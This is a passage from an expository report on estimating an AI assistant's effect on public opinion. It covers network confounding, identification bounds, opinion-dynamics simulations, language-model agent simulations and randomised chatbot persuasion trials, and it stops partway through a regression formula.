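"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) proves that influence and homophily cannot be separated in observational data when friends share traits nobody has measured. Suppose distrust of authority makes people more likely to become friends and also affects their view of a policy. Dev's opinion last month is a clue to how distrustful Dev is. Because Carla is Dev's friend, it is also a clue to how distrustful she is, which helps to predict her opinion this month. Dev's past opinion therefore predicts Carla's present one even if they never talk about politics. Adjusting for Carla's own past opinion does not solve this problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear.

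One proposed solution uses one-sided friendships. If Carla names Dev as a friend but Dev does not name Carla, influence should run mostly from Dev to Carla, whereas their similarity should be the same in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people whose opinions did not affect one another but depended on a hidden trait that also shaped their friendships. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the estimated influence was still stronger from the named friend to the person who named them, as it would be if the influence were real.

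A second simulation is more relevant to comparing users with non-users. Each person has a fixed trait, and people with the same trait are more likely to be connected. Everyone starts with an opinion chosen by a coin toss, then people repeatedly copy the opinion of a random neighbour. The trait has no effect on opinion, but after a while it predicts opinion, because copying makes neighbours agree and neighbours tend to share the trait. In one run the association was significant in one direction and later in the other. If the trait is "uses an AI assistant" and users mostly know other users, the two groups' opinions could come to differ by several points even if the assistant persuaded nobody.

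Friends also live under the same conditions. They may read the same local paper or lose their jobs when the same factory closes. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes shared conditions and homophily as nearly ubiquitous in studies of social networks.

Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers can solve the homophily problem by observing either every shared trait that affects opinion or every one that affects who becomes friends with whom. They discuss a study of an instant-messaging service that matched users on 46 characteristics, and point out that the effect of any relevant characteristic missing from the 46 would still have been counted as influence. An assistant's developer may know a lot about its users from their conversations, but it has no such record for people who never use the assistant.

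### What it takes to rule out the worst case

These results are less discouraging than they look because they allow for implausible patterns of influence. To prove their second theorem, Basse and Airoldi construct a population whose opinions are the same under every arrangement except when everybody has the treatment or nobody does. For an assistant, this would mean that average opinion could be 44 when all but one person in a country of 64 million has it, then jump to 100 when the last person signs up. An assumption that rules out such jumps is easy to accept, and this proof fails under it.

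But assuming that opinion changes smoothly with the share of users is not enough to estimate the global effect. Opinion changes smoothly in both countries at the start of this section, and we still cannot tell their global effects apart. Useful assumptions connect the arrangements we can observe with the one we need to know about.

Manski (2013) describes a range of assumptions about social interactions, from each person responding only to their own treatment to anyone's treatment possibly affecting anyone else. In between, influence may stay within known groups, or it may depend on how many other people are treated but not on which people.

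**Local influence.** Basse and Airoldi show that an unbiased estimator exists if only the people within a few steps of someone in the social network can affect that person. The estimator uses people whose whole circle has the assistant and people whose whole circle lacks it, and both are rare. If everyone has 30 contacts and a coin toss decides each person's access, the chance that a given person and all 30 contacts have it is one in about 2.1 billion. A country of 64 million would probably have no such person. Experimenters can make such people more common by assigning access to whole clusters of friends together, as the section on connected populations explains.

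The assumption is also doubtful for an assistant that a whole nation uses. Ben may repeat an argument to Ana, who repeats it to a colleague. With 100 contacts each and no overlap between circles, a person is within two steps of about 10,000 people and within three steps of nearly a million. Some people also reach everyone at once. In the 2010 working paper, Manski found that random assignment generically has no identifying power when some people are "leaders" who may affect outcomes throughout the population. A newsreader who prepares her scripts with the assistant would be such a leader. Whether or not she used it on a given evening, her whole audience hears the same broadcast, so users and non-users are affected alike.

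**Known network features and linearity.** A researcher can also assume that other people's use matters only through a summary, such as the fraction of a person's contacts who use the assistant, and that opinion rises linearly with that fraction. If people in the example's first country respond to their own contacts this way, those with 80% of their contacts using the assistant would be 3.6 points higher than similar people with 20%. Dividing 3.6 by the difference of 0.6 recovers the spillover of 6 points. Spohn, Henckel and Maathuis (2023), in *A Graphical Approach to Treatment Effect Estimation with Observational Network Data*, prove that assumptions of this kind identify the global effect even when people choose their own treatment. They applied the method to mask rules and the spread of COVID-19 in Switzerland.

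Their proof requires a known network and measurements of whatever affects both a person's treatment and that person's outcome. It also assumes that people affect each other only through their treatments, which rules out the hidden similarity between friends that worried Shalizi and Thomas. To meet the network requirement for an assistant, a researcher would need a map of who discusses politics with whom, linked to records of who uses the assistant. A social media platform may hold part of such a map, but its data leave out conversations at home and at work.

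Assuming that spillover is linear becomes risky once nearly everyone uses the assistant. Suppose spillover adds six points to opinion as the share of a person's contacts who use the assistant rises from zero to half, then stops growing. If everyone's share is now between 60% and 90%, the data will show no spillover. A straight line fitted to those data and extended to zero users would put opinion without the assistant six points too high.

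**Separate populations.** Spohn and colleagues mention a common assumption, known as partial interference, that people may influence each other within each of several populations but not between them. Under this assumption, a researcher could tell the two countries in the example apart by comparing populations that have different shares of users but are otherwise alike. Raising the share of users from 50% to 80% would raise the non-users' average from 43 to 44.8 in the first country and leave it at 43 in the second.

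School classes might be nearly separate, but towns in one country share television channels, party leaders and social media feeds. For a nationwide assistant, the smallest population that is even roughly separate may therefore be a country or a language community. The sample is then only a few dozen countries, even if millions of people answer the survey, and those countries differ in many ways besides their use of assistants.

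### Bounds instead of a single number

None of these assumptions is safe, but a researcher can still find a range of possible answers. Manski argues that social scientists have been wrong to treat identification as a matter of yes or no. He recommends asking first what the data imply with no further assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. Each added assumption makes the answer more precise, but stronger assumptions also make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

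In the survey from the start of this section, half the population uses the assistant. Users average 45 and non-users 43, so actual opinion averages 44. How far has the assistant moved that average, compared with a world where nobody has the assistant?

| Assumptions | Opinion if nobody used it | Points added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions lie between 0 and 100 | 0 to 100 | −56 to 44 |
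| Also, nobody's use lowers anyone's support | 0 to 43 | 1 to 44 |
| Also, the formula holds and $s$ is at most three times $d$ | 40 to 43 | 1 to 4 |

The second row follows from the coin toss, which makes the non-users a fair sample of the country. Opinion would therefore average 43 if a typical person lost the assistant while half the country kept it. Taking the assistant away from that half too can only lower the figure. The third row limits $s$ to 6 because the direct effect is 2.

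Ranges like these can settle some cases. With a limit of half a point, the second row shows a violation, and with a limit of five points, the third row shows compliance. A limit of two points falls inside both ranges, so the data cannot show whether it was exceeded. A collective-effect constraint should therefore specify who bears the burden of proof. A regulator who must prove a violation has to show that the lower end of the range is above the limit, while a developer who must prove compliance has to show that the upper end is within it.

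*Treatment response with social interactions* (Lazzati, 2015) studies the assumption in the second row, known as monotonicity, in interacting populations. It derives monotonicity restrictions from economic theory, uses them to find the narrowest bounds that the data allow, and applies the method to the effect of police numbers on crime in New York state. The bounds cover the whole distribution of outcomes, so a rule about the share of people in favour or the spread of opinion could also use this approach.

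Whether monotonicity is plausible depends on how the assistant is used. It is plausible for an editing tool that tilts most posts on a topic the same way, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found for several topics, provided readers do not react against what they read. It is harder to defend for X's "Explain this post" button, because Grok tended to support both pro-choice and pro-life posts, which could push their readers in opposite directions.

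Shalizi and Thomas also suggest finding bounds for their problem, but leave this to future research. They show that a regression coefficient alone cannot provide a bound, since hidden traits of the right strength could produce any coefficient.

### What a launch reveals

Over a few years, a national launch can take a country from nobody having the assistant to nearly everybody using it or reading things it helped to write, which no half-and-half experiment can do. These two states are close to the two arrangements that Basse and Airoldi's first theorem requires an experiment to reach. A national average also includes every spillover, whether between friends or through the news, so researchers don't need a map of the network.

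The two arrangements occur at different dates, though, and $a$ can change in between. Suppose average opinion was 40 at launch and is 48 now that everyone uses the assistant. If the direct effect is 2, the other six points could be spillover, as in the first country, or a recession could have raised $a$ from 40 to 46.

Before-and-after studies replace the problem of who influences whom with the problem of what else happened in the meantime. This may be an improvement, because researchers can estimate how $a$ would have moved without the assistant by using decades of polls from before any assistant existed and sometimes a comparable place where the launch came later, whereas no similar record exists of who changes whose mind.

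## Simulated baselines from models of opinion change

A researcher who cannot observe what public opinion would have been without the assistant can try to simulate it. She starts with an opinion-dynamics model, a set of equations or rules for how people revise their opinions after hearing others, and adds a term for the assistant. She fits the model's parameters to data or assumes plausible values, then runs the model with and without the assistant's term. The run without the term is the baseline, and the difference between the runs is the assistant's estimated effect.

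These models include spillover, unlike the learned user model of Carroll and colleagues, which simulated each user separately. They also simulate both everybody having the assistant and nobody having it, which a real experiment cannot do at the same time. However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model.

Tsirtsis and colleagues provide the most complete example for AI assistants. They estimated the model's term for the assistant from real edited posts and assumed most of the other terms.

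### Turning an editor's lean into a function

The simulation needs a function $f$ that takes the opinion in a user's draft and returns the opinion in the polished version. Using data from the polishing tests described in the opening section, Tsirtsis and colleagues plotted the scores of gemma-3-12b-it's rewrites against the scores of the originals for each topic and drew a smooth curve through the points. If no AI is involved, $f(x)=x$.

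The scores come from five classifiers that compare a text with typical texts for and against. Together they labelled about 87% of the Twitter posts correctly. Each score is the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, so treating 0.96 as a stronger opinion than 0.70 is an assumption. Polishing may simply make a post easier to classify, which would raise the scores of favourable posts and lower those of hostile ones. This would not explain a lean in one direction, but it could distort the shape of the curve.

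Two assumptions about users also affect the result, in opposite directions. The main analysis leaves out rewrites that changed sides, because a user would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts their view. Such reversals were common on some topics. For example, about 61% of gemma-3-12b-it's rewrites of posts against feminism came out in favour of it. If some users post these without reading them closely, the real lean is stronger than the estimate. The simulation also assumes that people who use the editor accept whatever it returns. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not measure what users accept, and the lean would be weaker if some users reject or tone down the editor's suggestions.

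The same kind of function could describe X's "Explain this post" button, with the stance of the post as input and the stance of Grok's explanation as output. The audit measured Grok's lean as the share of claims supporting pro-life posts minus the share supporting pro-choice posts. The lean was 0.24 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.38), and the guideline about mainstream narratives accounted for 0.20 of it. These figures are based on counts of claims and do not measure how far an explanation moves a given post's score, so the model cannot use them directly. The simulations also cover only editing. With suitable scores, someone could run the model for Grok with and without the guideline to approximate a neutral-version baseline.

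### The update rule and the size of the shift

Tsirtsis and colleagues build on a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an innate opinion $x_i(0)$ and repeatedly averages it with the opinions they perceive among their contacts:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f\big(x_j(t)\big).$$

The number $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, is person $i$'s stubbornness, the weight they give their innate opinion. $W_{ij}$ is the share of person $i$'s attention that goes to person $j$, and these shares add up to 1. Setting $f(x)=x$ gives the original Friedkin-Johnsen model, which is the baseline.

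In this model, having no AI is equivalent to everyone using an editor that never favors a side, so the no-AI and neutral-version baselines are the same. They might differ in reality, for example if a neutral editor led people to post more often. A removal baseline would need a separate function for the rival editors that users would switch to.

Tsirtsis and colleagues use a straight line, $f(x)=mx+(1-m)\nu$, to get exact results. The AI's neutral point, $\nu$, is the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and $1-m$ is the strength of its pull towards that point. With $m=0.9$ and $\nu=0.8$, a draft at 0.50 comes out at 0.53. This is like giving everyone an extra contact who always holds the opinion $\nu$.

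Opinions then settle at a unique equilibrium $\tilde x$. If $x^*$ is the equilibrium without AI, their Proposition 3.2 gives the shift for every person:

$$\tilde x-x^*=(1-m)\,(I-mC)^{-1}\,(I-\Lambda)\,\big[\nu\mathbf 1-Wx^*\big].$$

$\Lambda$ is a matrix with everyone's stubbornness on its diagonal, and $C=(I-\Lambda)W$. The bracket at the right of the formula is the gap between the AI's neutral point and what each person would hear from their contacts in the baseline world. Multiplying by $I-\Lambda$ and $1-m$ gives the part of that gap that each person takes on at first. The inverse matrix equals $I+mC+m^2C^2+\dots$, which adds the effect of each further round of conversation. The baseline $x^*$ is an input to the formula, so calculating the shift requires first knowing or assuming the baseline.

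Proposition 3.3 gives the shift in the average when everyone is equally stubborn and everyone's total influence on others is the same, as it is when friends influence each other equally:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}\times(1-m)\big(\nu-\bar x(0)\big).$$

The second part is the one-off bias, the average change the AI would make by editing everyone's innate opinion once. The fraction is the factor by which the network enlarges or shrinks that bias.

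With $\lambda=0.3$, $m=0.9$, $\nu=0.8$ and an average innate opinion of 0.5, the one-off bias is $0.1\times0.3=0.03$. Multiplying it by $0.7/0.37=1.89$ gives a shift of 0.057, or 5.7 points on a 100-point scale. In the first round, people take on 70% of the bias in what they read, which moves the average by 0.021. Each later round adds 63% (0.7 × 0.9) of the previous round's change, so the next two rounds add 0.013 and 0.008, and the total approaches 0.057.

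With $\lambda=0.1$, the factor rises to 4.74 and the shift to 0.142. The network enlarges the bias only when $m(1-\lambda)>\lambda$, which here means stubbornness $\lambda$ below about 0.47. Above that threshold, the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias.

### A simulation on the Twitter network

Real networks and editing curves do not satisfy the conditions of Proposition 3.3, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on a network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follower links. They gave each user a stubbornness close to a chosen average and an innate opinion near either 0.25 or 0.75. They then picked a random fraction $\phi$ of users as adopters and applied the curve for gemma-3-12b-it to every post those users made. They ran each simulation for 100 steps and repeated it 20 times.

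The baseline is the run with $\phi=0$. In one setting, 40% of users leaned in favour of abortion at the start and average stubbornness was 0.3. The average opinion remained against abortion in the baseline and moved towards "in favour" as adoption rose. When Tsirtsis and colleagues fixed adoption at 60% and varied both stubbornness and the initial split of opinion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Results were similar on networks from Facebook and Google Plus.

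The figure of 8.9 is the maximum over a set of assumed populations, and it depends heavily on stubbornness. In the linear formula, the factor is always below $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, so it could reach 8.9 only if stubbornness $\lambda$ were about 0.1 or lower. The figure is also a ratio, while a collective-effect constraint limits the shift in points. If the one-off bias were 0.002, a shift 8.9 times as large would still be under two points.

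The simulation takes its follower links and editing curve from data but assigns opinions at random, whereas real friends tend to agree. Under the conditions of Proposition 3.3, the random assignment does not affect the average opinion, but it would matter for a rule about how much opinions vary.

The simulation also shows how comparing users with non-users can miss an assistant's effect. An adopter's polished posts change what the adopter's followers read, but affect the adopter's own opinion only through replies from people the adopter has influenced. Almost the whole effect is therefore spillover. Since adopters are a random sample, their average opinion should end up about the same as everyone else's, and the comparison would show roughly no effect however far the whole population had moved.

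### The same average without any AI

Suppose pollsters find that average opinion has settled at 0.557, as in the worked example. Under the conditions of Proposition 3.3, the average in the no-AI model settles at the average innate opinion, so a population whose innate average is 0.557 would end up there without an assistant. Newspapers and television could have produced that average. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) points out that the fixed term in the Friedkin-Johnsen model may come from the media instead of from people's initial opinions.

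| | World with the assistant | World with other media only |
|---|---|---|
| Average innate opinion | 0.500 | 0.557 |
| One-off bias of the assistant | 0.030 | none |
| Final average | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Assistant's effect | 0.057 | 0 |

Polling every individual would not solve the problem, because different innate opinions could have produced exactly the same final opinions without AI. Working backwards through the update rule gives those innate opinions. In this example, each person's innate opinion has to rise by 0.233 times the gap between 0.8 and the average final opinion of their contacts. The only exceptions are cases where someone's innate opinion would have to fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

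Following opinion over time helps in principle, because the two worlds take slightly different paths. Suppose both start at 0.500 and the media raise innate opinion all at once. After two rounds, the average is 0.534 in the world with the assistant and 0.529 in the other. But the gap never grows beyond about half a percentage point, and a poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points. To tell the worlds apart, a researcher needs information beyond the final opinions, such as what people thought before the assistant arrived and what the media told them afterwards.

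### Fitting the models to real opinions

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has predicted opinions well in small groups. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 30 groups of four people, who considered dilemmas such as whether to put an inheritance into risky investments. Participants recorded their opinions before and after a 15-minute discussion. They also each divided a set of chips among the group to show how much each person had influenced them. With these chip allocations as the influence weights, the model's predictions were close to the final opinions participants recorded.

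Researchers can't directly measure how much weight everyone in a country gives to other people's opinions, so they have to infer the weights from the opinions themselves. Ravazzi and colleagues show that even if researchers know everyone's initial and final opinions on many topics, different models can fit the data exactly unless they also know how stubborn people are. For example, the same final opinions can result if someone is firmly attached to an innate opinion, or if they are less attached to it but change slowly because they give more weight to their current opinion.

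This ambiguity is a limited problem for a baseline, because both versions also predict the same eventual shift from an AI editor, provided the editor changes only what people read from others. This follows from rearranging the update rule. The versions differ in how quickly the shift happens, so a company that assesses its risks once a year could not tell from such data how much of the eventual shift had already happened.

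Even if the researcher knows how stubborn people are, she needs their opinions on at least as many topics as there are people. She needs far fewer if each person listens to only a few others. But by the formula Ravazzi and colleagues report for this case, a population with stubbornness 0.1 requires about 11 times as many topics as one with stubbornness 0.3. Measurement is therefore hardest in the least stubborn populations, where an AI's lean grows the most.

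Surveys and platforms rarely record opinions as precise numbers. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) considers the case where people only report whether their opinion is above some threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, a move from 0.51 to 0.95 would not show up in the data, while a move from 0.49 to 0.51 would look like a complete change of mind.

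Bounded-confidence models, in which people ignore opinions too far from their own, have similar difficulties. When two people meet and their opinions differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, each moves a fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the other. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could recover $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ from nearly ideal data: everyone's initial opinion, a record of every meeting, and whether each meeting changed the participants' opinions. With $\mu$ known, the estimate of $\varepsilon$ became accurate as the number of meetings grew. The estimate of $\mu$ tended to be too high, and more meetings did not remove this bias. When they estimated both together, the measure of fit sometimes had several peaks, so a computer search could settle on the wrong values. Data on an actual public would contain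 almost none of the information they assumed.

A more direct test is whether a fitted model can predict opinions it has not yet seen. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four models, two of them bounded-confidence models, to early waves of the European Social Survey and used them to predict later waves. They compared each model's total error $E(M)$ with the error $E(M_0)$ of simply repeating the previous wave:

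$$V=1-\frac{E(M)}{E(M_0)}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model did no better than assuming no change, and a negative score means it did worse. On artificial data that the models had generated, the procedure worked when opinions moved enough. On the survey data, the models failed to predict future waves. Most also "froze" during fitting, meaning that the best parameters made the simulated people stop influencing one another. A frozen model would just return opinions at launch, so using it as a baseline would have all the faults of using those opinions directly.

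Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinion change appears completely incompatible with these models. Their tests on artificial data suggest another possible reason for the freezing. When opinions barely moved, assuming no change could be more accurate than even the model that had produced the data, because the model's randomness added more error than its rules removed. For one of the four models, this happened in 72% of runs. Survey averages often move slowly, so a correct model might fail this test too. The Friedkin-Johnsen model was not among the four, and anyone who wanted to use it to enforce a limit would have to test it the same way first.

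Some recent results are more encouraging. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025) reports success with a simple rule in which people copy others' opinions. *D-MODD* (2026) measures how likely users of a large online social network are to move from one opinion to another, then builds a model from those probabilities instead of assuming a rule.

Good predictions of this kind are necessary but not enough. Both worlds in the table above have the same predicted final average, 0.557, so a correct prediction would not show which one is real. Fitting a model to people who already use assistants or read edited posts also risks including some of the assistant's influence in the ordinary parameters, where it will remain when the researcher switches off the AI term. She can avoid this by using data from before the first assistants, but then she has to assume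 people still influence each other in the same way.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers increasingly replace the equations with language models. Each simulated person, or agent, is a language model given a written description of the person it represents. The agents read one another's messages, write replies and report their opinions. This lets a researcher test an assistant on actual text, without reducing every post to a number. But the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that the approach depends on language models reproducing human behaviour, and that they represent some groups better than others because of imbalances in their training data.

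The evidence so far is mixed. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) calibrated agents on real social media data and compared their opinions with the predictions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The two often produced comparable changes across the whole population. In one case, though, the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted that two political coalitions would become more neutral, while in the agent simulation one of those coalitions moved to full approval and all the others stayed where they were. Because the study compared two models with each other, even complete agreement would not have shown that either one matched what people did.

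A bias towards accuracy is a more serious problem for a no-AI baseline. According to *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026), Chuang and colleagues found that language-model agents tend to produce accurate information and drift towards consensus whatever character they are playing. In the vaccine example from the section on comparison worlds, real people without assistants might go on believing the mistake for years. Simulated people would probably drop it quickly, so the assistant would seem to have corrected nothing.

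Agents may also share the lean of the assistant under study, since models from different companies lean in similar ways. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that a model's stated opinions correlate moderately with the lean in its editing ($r=0.41$). The agents could therefore lean in the assistant's direction before the researcher adds the assistant.

The linear formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agents' messages have the same tilt as the assistant's edits in the worked example. The run meant to have no AI then settles at 0.557 instead of 0.500. Adding the assistant tilts every message a second time, and the average settles at 0.592. The difference between the runs is 0.035, but the true effect is 0.057, so the assistant would pass a test with a limit of 0.05 even though its effect exceeds that limit.

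The latest studies make limited claims about what their agents represent. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulates groups of agents that hold opinions on a five-point scale and remember their last four encounters. It warns that simulated participants flatten the differences between social identities and may not respond to social influence as people do, and it presents its findings as hypotheses to test on humans. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) aims only for an "internal causal contrast within a synthetic system".

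On this evidence, language-model agents cannot yet stand in for people who have never encountered an AI. Researchers could test the agents against repeated surveys of the same people from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, using a model trained only on text that predates the surveys so that it could not have memorised the results. Success would make a simulation without AI more believable for that period, but it would be weaker evidence of how people would be talking today if assistants had never existed.

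### Learning the baseline from past events

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making*, use records of real events to try to learn how opinion develops with and without an intervention. Their system is meant to help authorities decide how to respond to a controversy on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, through official announcements, guidance through the media, rebuttals of rumours or moderation of accounts. It does not cover AI assistants, but estimating an assistant's effect on opinion is a problem of the same form.

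Ren and colleagues collected 539 cascades (a cascade is a post with its reposts and comments) and found a verified intervention in 120 of them. For each hour, they calculated attention (a weighted count of posts), sentiment (a score from automatic text analysis) and polarization (how much the sentiment scores varied). All three measures are based on posts, so they can miss opinions that people keep to themselves.

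Authorities tend to make announcements when attention is near its peak and about to fall anyway, so a simple comparison of events with and without an intervention would mislead. Ren and colleagues address this with three neural networks. The first estimates which posts triggered which others. The second summarizes the first 12 hours of an event. It is trained to make this summary less useful for predicting whether the authorities intervened, so that events with and without an intervention become more comparable. The third uses the summary and a description of the intervention to forecast the next 24 hours. Ren and colleagues get the baseline by keeping the summary, changing the description to "no intervention" and running the forecast again.

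The final test of the forecasts had only 37 events, and only eight included an intervention. When the system had to forecast from its own earlier predictions, its mean squared error was 0.050 for all 37 events and 0.030 for the eight with an intervention.

Another test makes the estimated effects hard to trust. When Ren and colleagues deleted the information about the intervention, the error on those eight events rose only from 0.0297 to 0.0302. They count this increase as support for including the information. But the estimated effect of an intervention is the change in the forecast when this information changes. If the forecasts are almost as accurate without it, their accuracy is very weak evidence that the estimated effects are right.

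The step that identifies which post triggered which is also weak on real data. On 290 hand-checked pairs of posts, it scored 0.627 at its preset threshold on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed links, which is lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by labelling every pair as a trigger.

The system estimates that media guidance reduced attention and that rumour rebuttals increased it. The confidence intervals account only for random variation in which events were sampled, and most of the events were also in the training data. Interpreting the estimates as causal requires assuming that nothing outside the recorded data influenced both the decision to intervene and the later course of the event. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee this. After the balancing step, a simple classifier could still predict better than chance which events had an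 intervention.

The method would be harder to apply to an assistant. The Weibo system could use 296 events that had no intervention to learn what happens without one. For an assistant in nationwide use, events without the assistant would have to come from before its launch, when much else was different too.

### Reporting a range with its assumptions

A simulation can still be useful if it reports how its result depends on the unknown quantities. The following table applies Proposition 3.3 to the AI editor from the worked example, with $m=0.9$ and $\nu=0.8$. Each entry is the shift in average opinion, in points out of 100.

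| Stubbornness | Average without AI: 40 | Average without AI: 50 | Average without AI: 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.9 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With a limit of five points, the editor breaks the rule in every column if stubbornness is 0.1 and complies in every column if it is 0.5 or 0.7. The choice of baseline changes the result only when stubbornness is 0.3. Measuring stubbornness could therefore settle the matter for a regulator even if the baseline remained uncertain. The table also shows that a small lean in an editor's output does not guarantee a small effect on the public, which someone looking only at the edited texts could easily miss.

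These conclusions hold only if the model is roughly right. Running it a thousand times would narrow the random error around each entry but would not show whether it is, because every run would use the same update rule and the same assumed baseline. Checking the model requires data from people. For instance, an experimenter could show randomly chosen participants messages with a known lean and measure how far their opinions move and how long the change lasts, which would help show which row of the table applies.

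## Experiments on individual users

A randomised trial can measure how much contact with an assistant changes a user's opinions, which the simulations had to assume. The experimenter randomly assigns some people to talk to the assistant, then asks everyone for their opinion. How useful the result is for estimating a baseline depends on what the comparison group did instead and whether the experimenter told the assistant to persuade.

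### Chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 100-point scale, chatted for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to move them towards a particular stance, and rated the statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

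Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who talked to the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the stance it argued for than a control group did. For the August 2024 version, the difference was 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, although the two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in the training that OpenAI added later. An estimate of an assistant's effect therefore applies to one version and can go out of date even if the product's name stays the same.

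Conversations with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from it did. An effect measured in a chat is therefore not a reliable guide to the effect of a summary or an explanation under a post.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used a stricter control. They assigned 5,198 Americans to watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition, to discuss the same policy with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or to watch an unrelated video. The unrelated video was a placebo, which took up participants' time and attention without making the argument. The chatbot and the teacher each raised the share of people in favour by about 13 percentage points over the placebo, and the researchers could not distinguish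 their effects. A second trial, with 5,267 people, covered three issues and compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisements did as well as the chatbot or slightly better.

### Two chatbots and no control group

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris (0) and Donald Trump (100) before the 2024 presidential election, then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of them. The experiments in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people) in 2025 used a similar design. Every participant in all three experiments talked to an AI that favoured a candidate, so the randomised comparison is between AIs arguing for opposing candidates.

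After the conversation, the two groups were 2.9 points apart in the US, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland (the Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot). A ten-point gap measures the effect of replacing a chatbot for one candidate with a chatbot for the other, but not how far either chatbot moved people from where they would have been without it. The chatbots could each have moved their groups five points in opposite directions, or one could have moved its group ten points and the other not at all.

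To estimate how much each AI contributed to the gap, Lin and colleagues compared participants' answers before and after the conversation. In Canada, the pro-Carney AI moved people 4.6 points towards Mark Carney, and the pro-Poilievre AI moved people 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre. The split in Poland was also almost even. An even split is plausible, but before-and-after comparisons don't have the protection of random assignment, because answers can change just from people answering the same question twice. In Canada, for example, Carney supporters who had said they were 100% certain to vote became 1.2 points less certain after an AI urged them to support Carney, while those who had been less certain became 5.4 points more certain. Anyone who starts at 100 can only stay there or fall, which is how Lin and colleagues explain the same pattern in Poland.

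Press reports are unreliable on which chatbot moved American voters more. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost four points after talking to the pro-Trump bot, and Trump voters about 2.3 points after talking to the pro-Harris bot. The regression in Lin and colleagues' supplement suggests the opposite. It implies a gap between the two bots' groups of about 3.7 points among people one standard deviation more favourable to Trump than average, and 2.1 points among people equally far on Harris's side. Since a bot that agreed with the participant had little effect on preference, Trump supporters probably moved more towards Harris than Harris supporters did towards Trump. Vote intentions fit this reading too. The pro-Harris bot raised the share of its group who would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump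 bot raised the share of its group who would vote for Trump by 1.4.

A fourth experiment did include a control AI for some participants. It concerned a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs, and its effects were much larger.

| Experiment | Comparison | Difference just afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UK, many issues, GPT-4o of March 2025 | No persuasive conversation | 11.8 |
| US, college tuition for undocumented immigrants | Unrelated video | about 13 (share in favour) |
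| US presidential election | AI for the other candidate | 2.9 |
| Canadian election | AI for the other candidate | 10.0 |
| Polish election | AI for the other candidate | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts ballot, voters without a strong view | AI for the other side | 22.7 |
| Massachusetts ballot, strong opponents | Control AI | 14.8 |

Most Americans had settled opinions of Trump, but probably few had thought much about a ballot question on psychedelics. These figures are rough because the Massachusetts groups were small, with about 50 people in each of the two groups of strong opponents. But 2.9 and 22.7 are far enough apart that a rule limiting opinion change on a particular issue needs an estimate for that issue, rather than one figure for all of politics.

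### How much remains after a month

A regulator who compares opinion with a baseline once a year cares mainly about lasting effects. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Chen and colleagues also surveyed their participants again, after five weeks, and 3,412 of the 5,198 answered. The effect on the share of people in favour had fallen from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so 38% of it remained. On an index that averaged three related questions on a five-point scale, the effect fell only from 0.363 to 0.206, so 57% remained. How much of an effect lasts therefore depends partly on which measure of opinion the rule uses.

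The American election experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Lin and colleagues report that 34% of the change lasted for more than a month. They obtained this figure by fitting

$$t_2-t_0=b_0+b_1\,(t_1-t_0)+b_2\,t_0 ,$$

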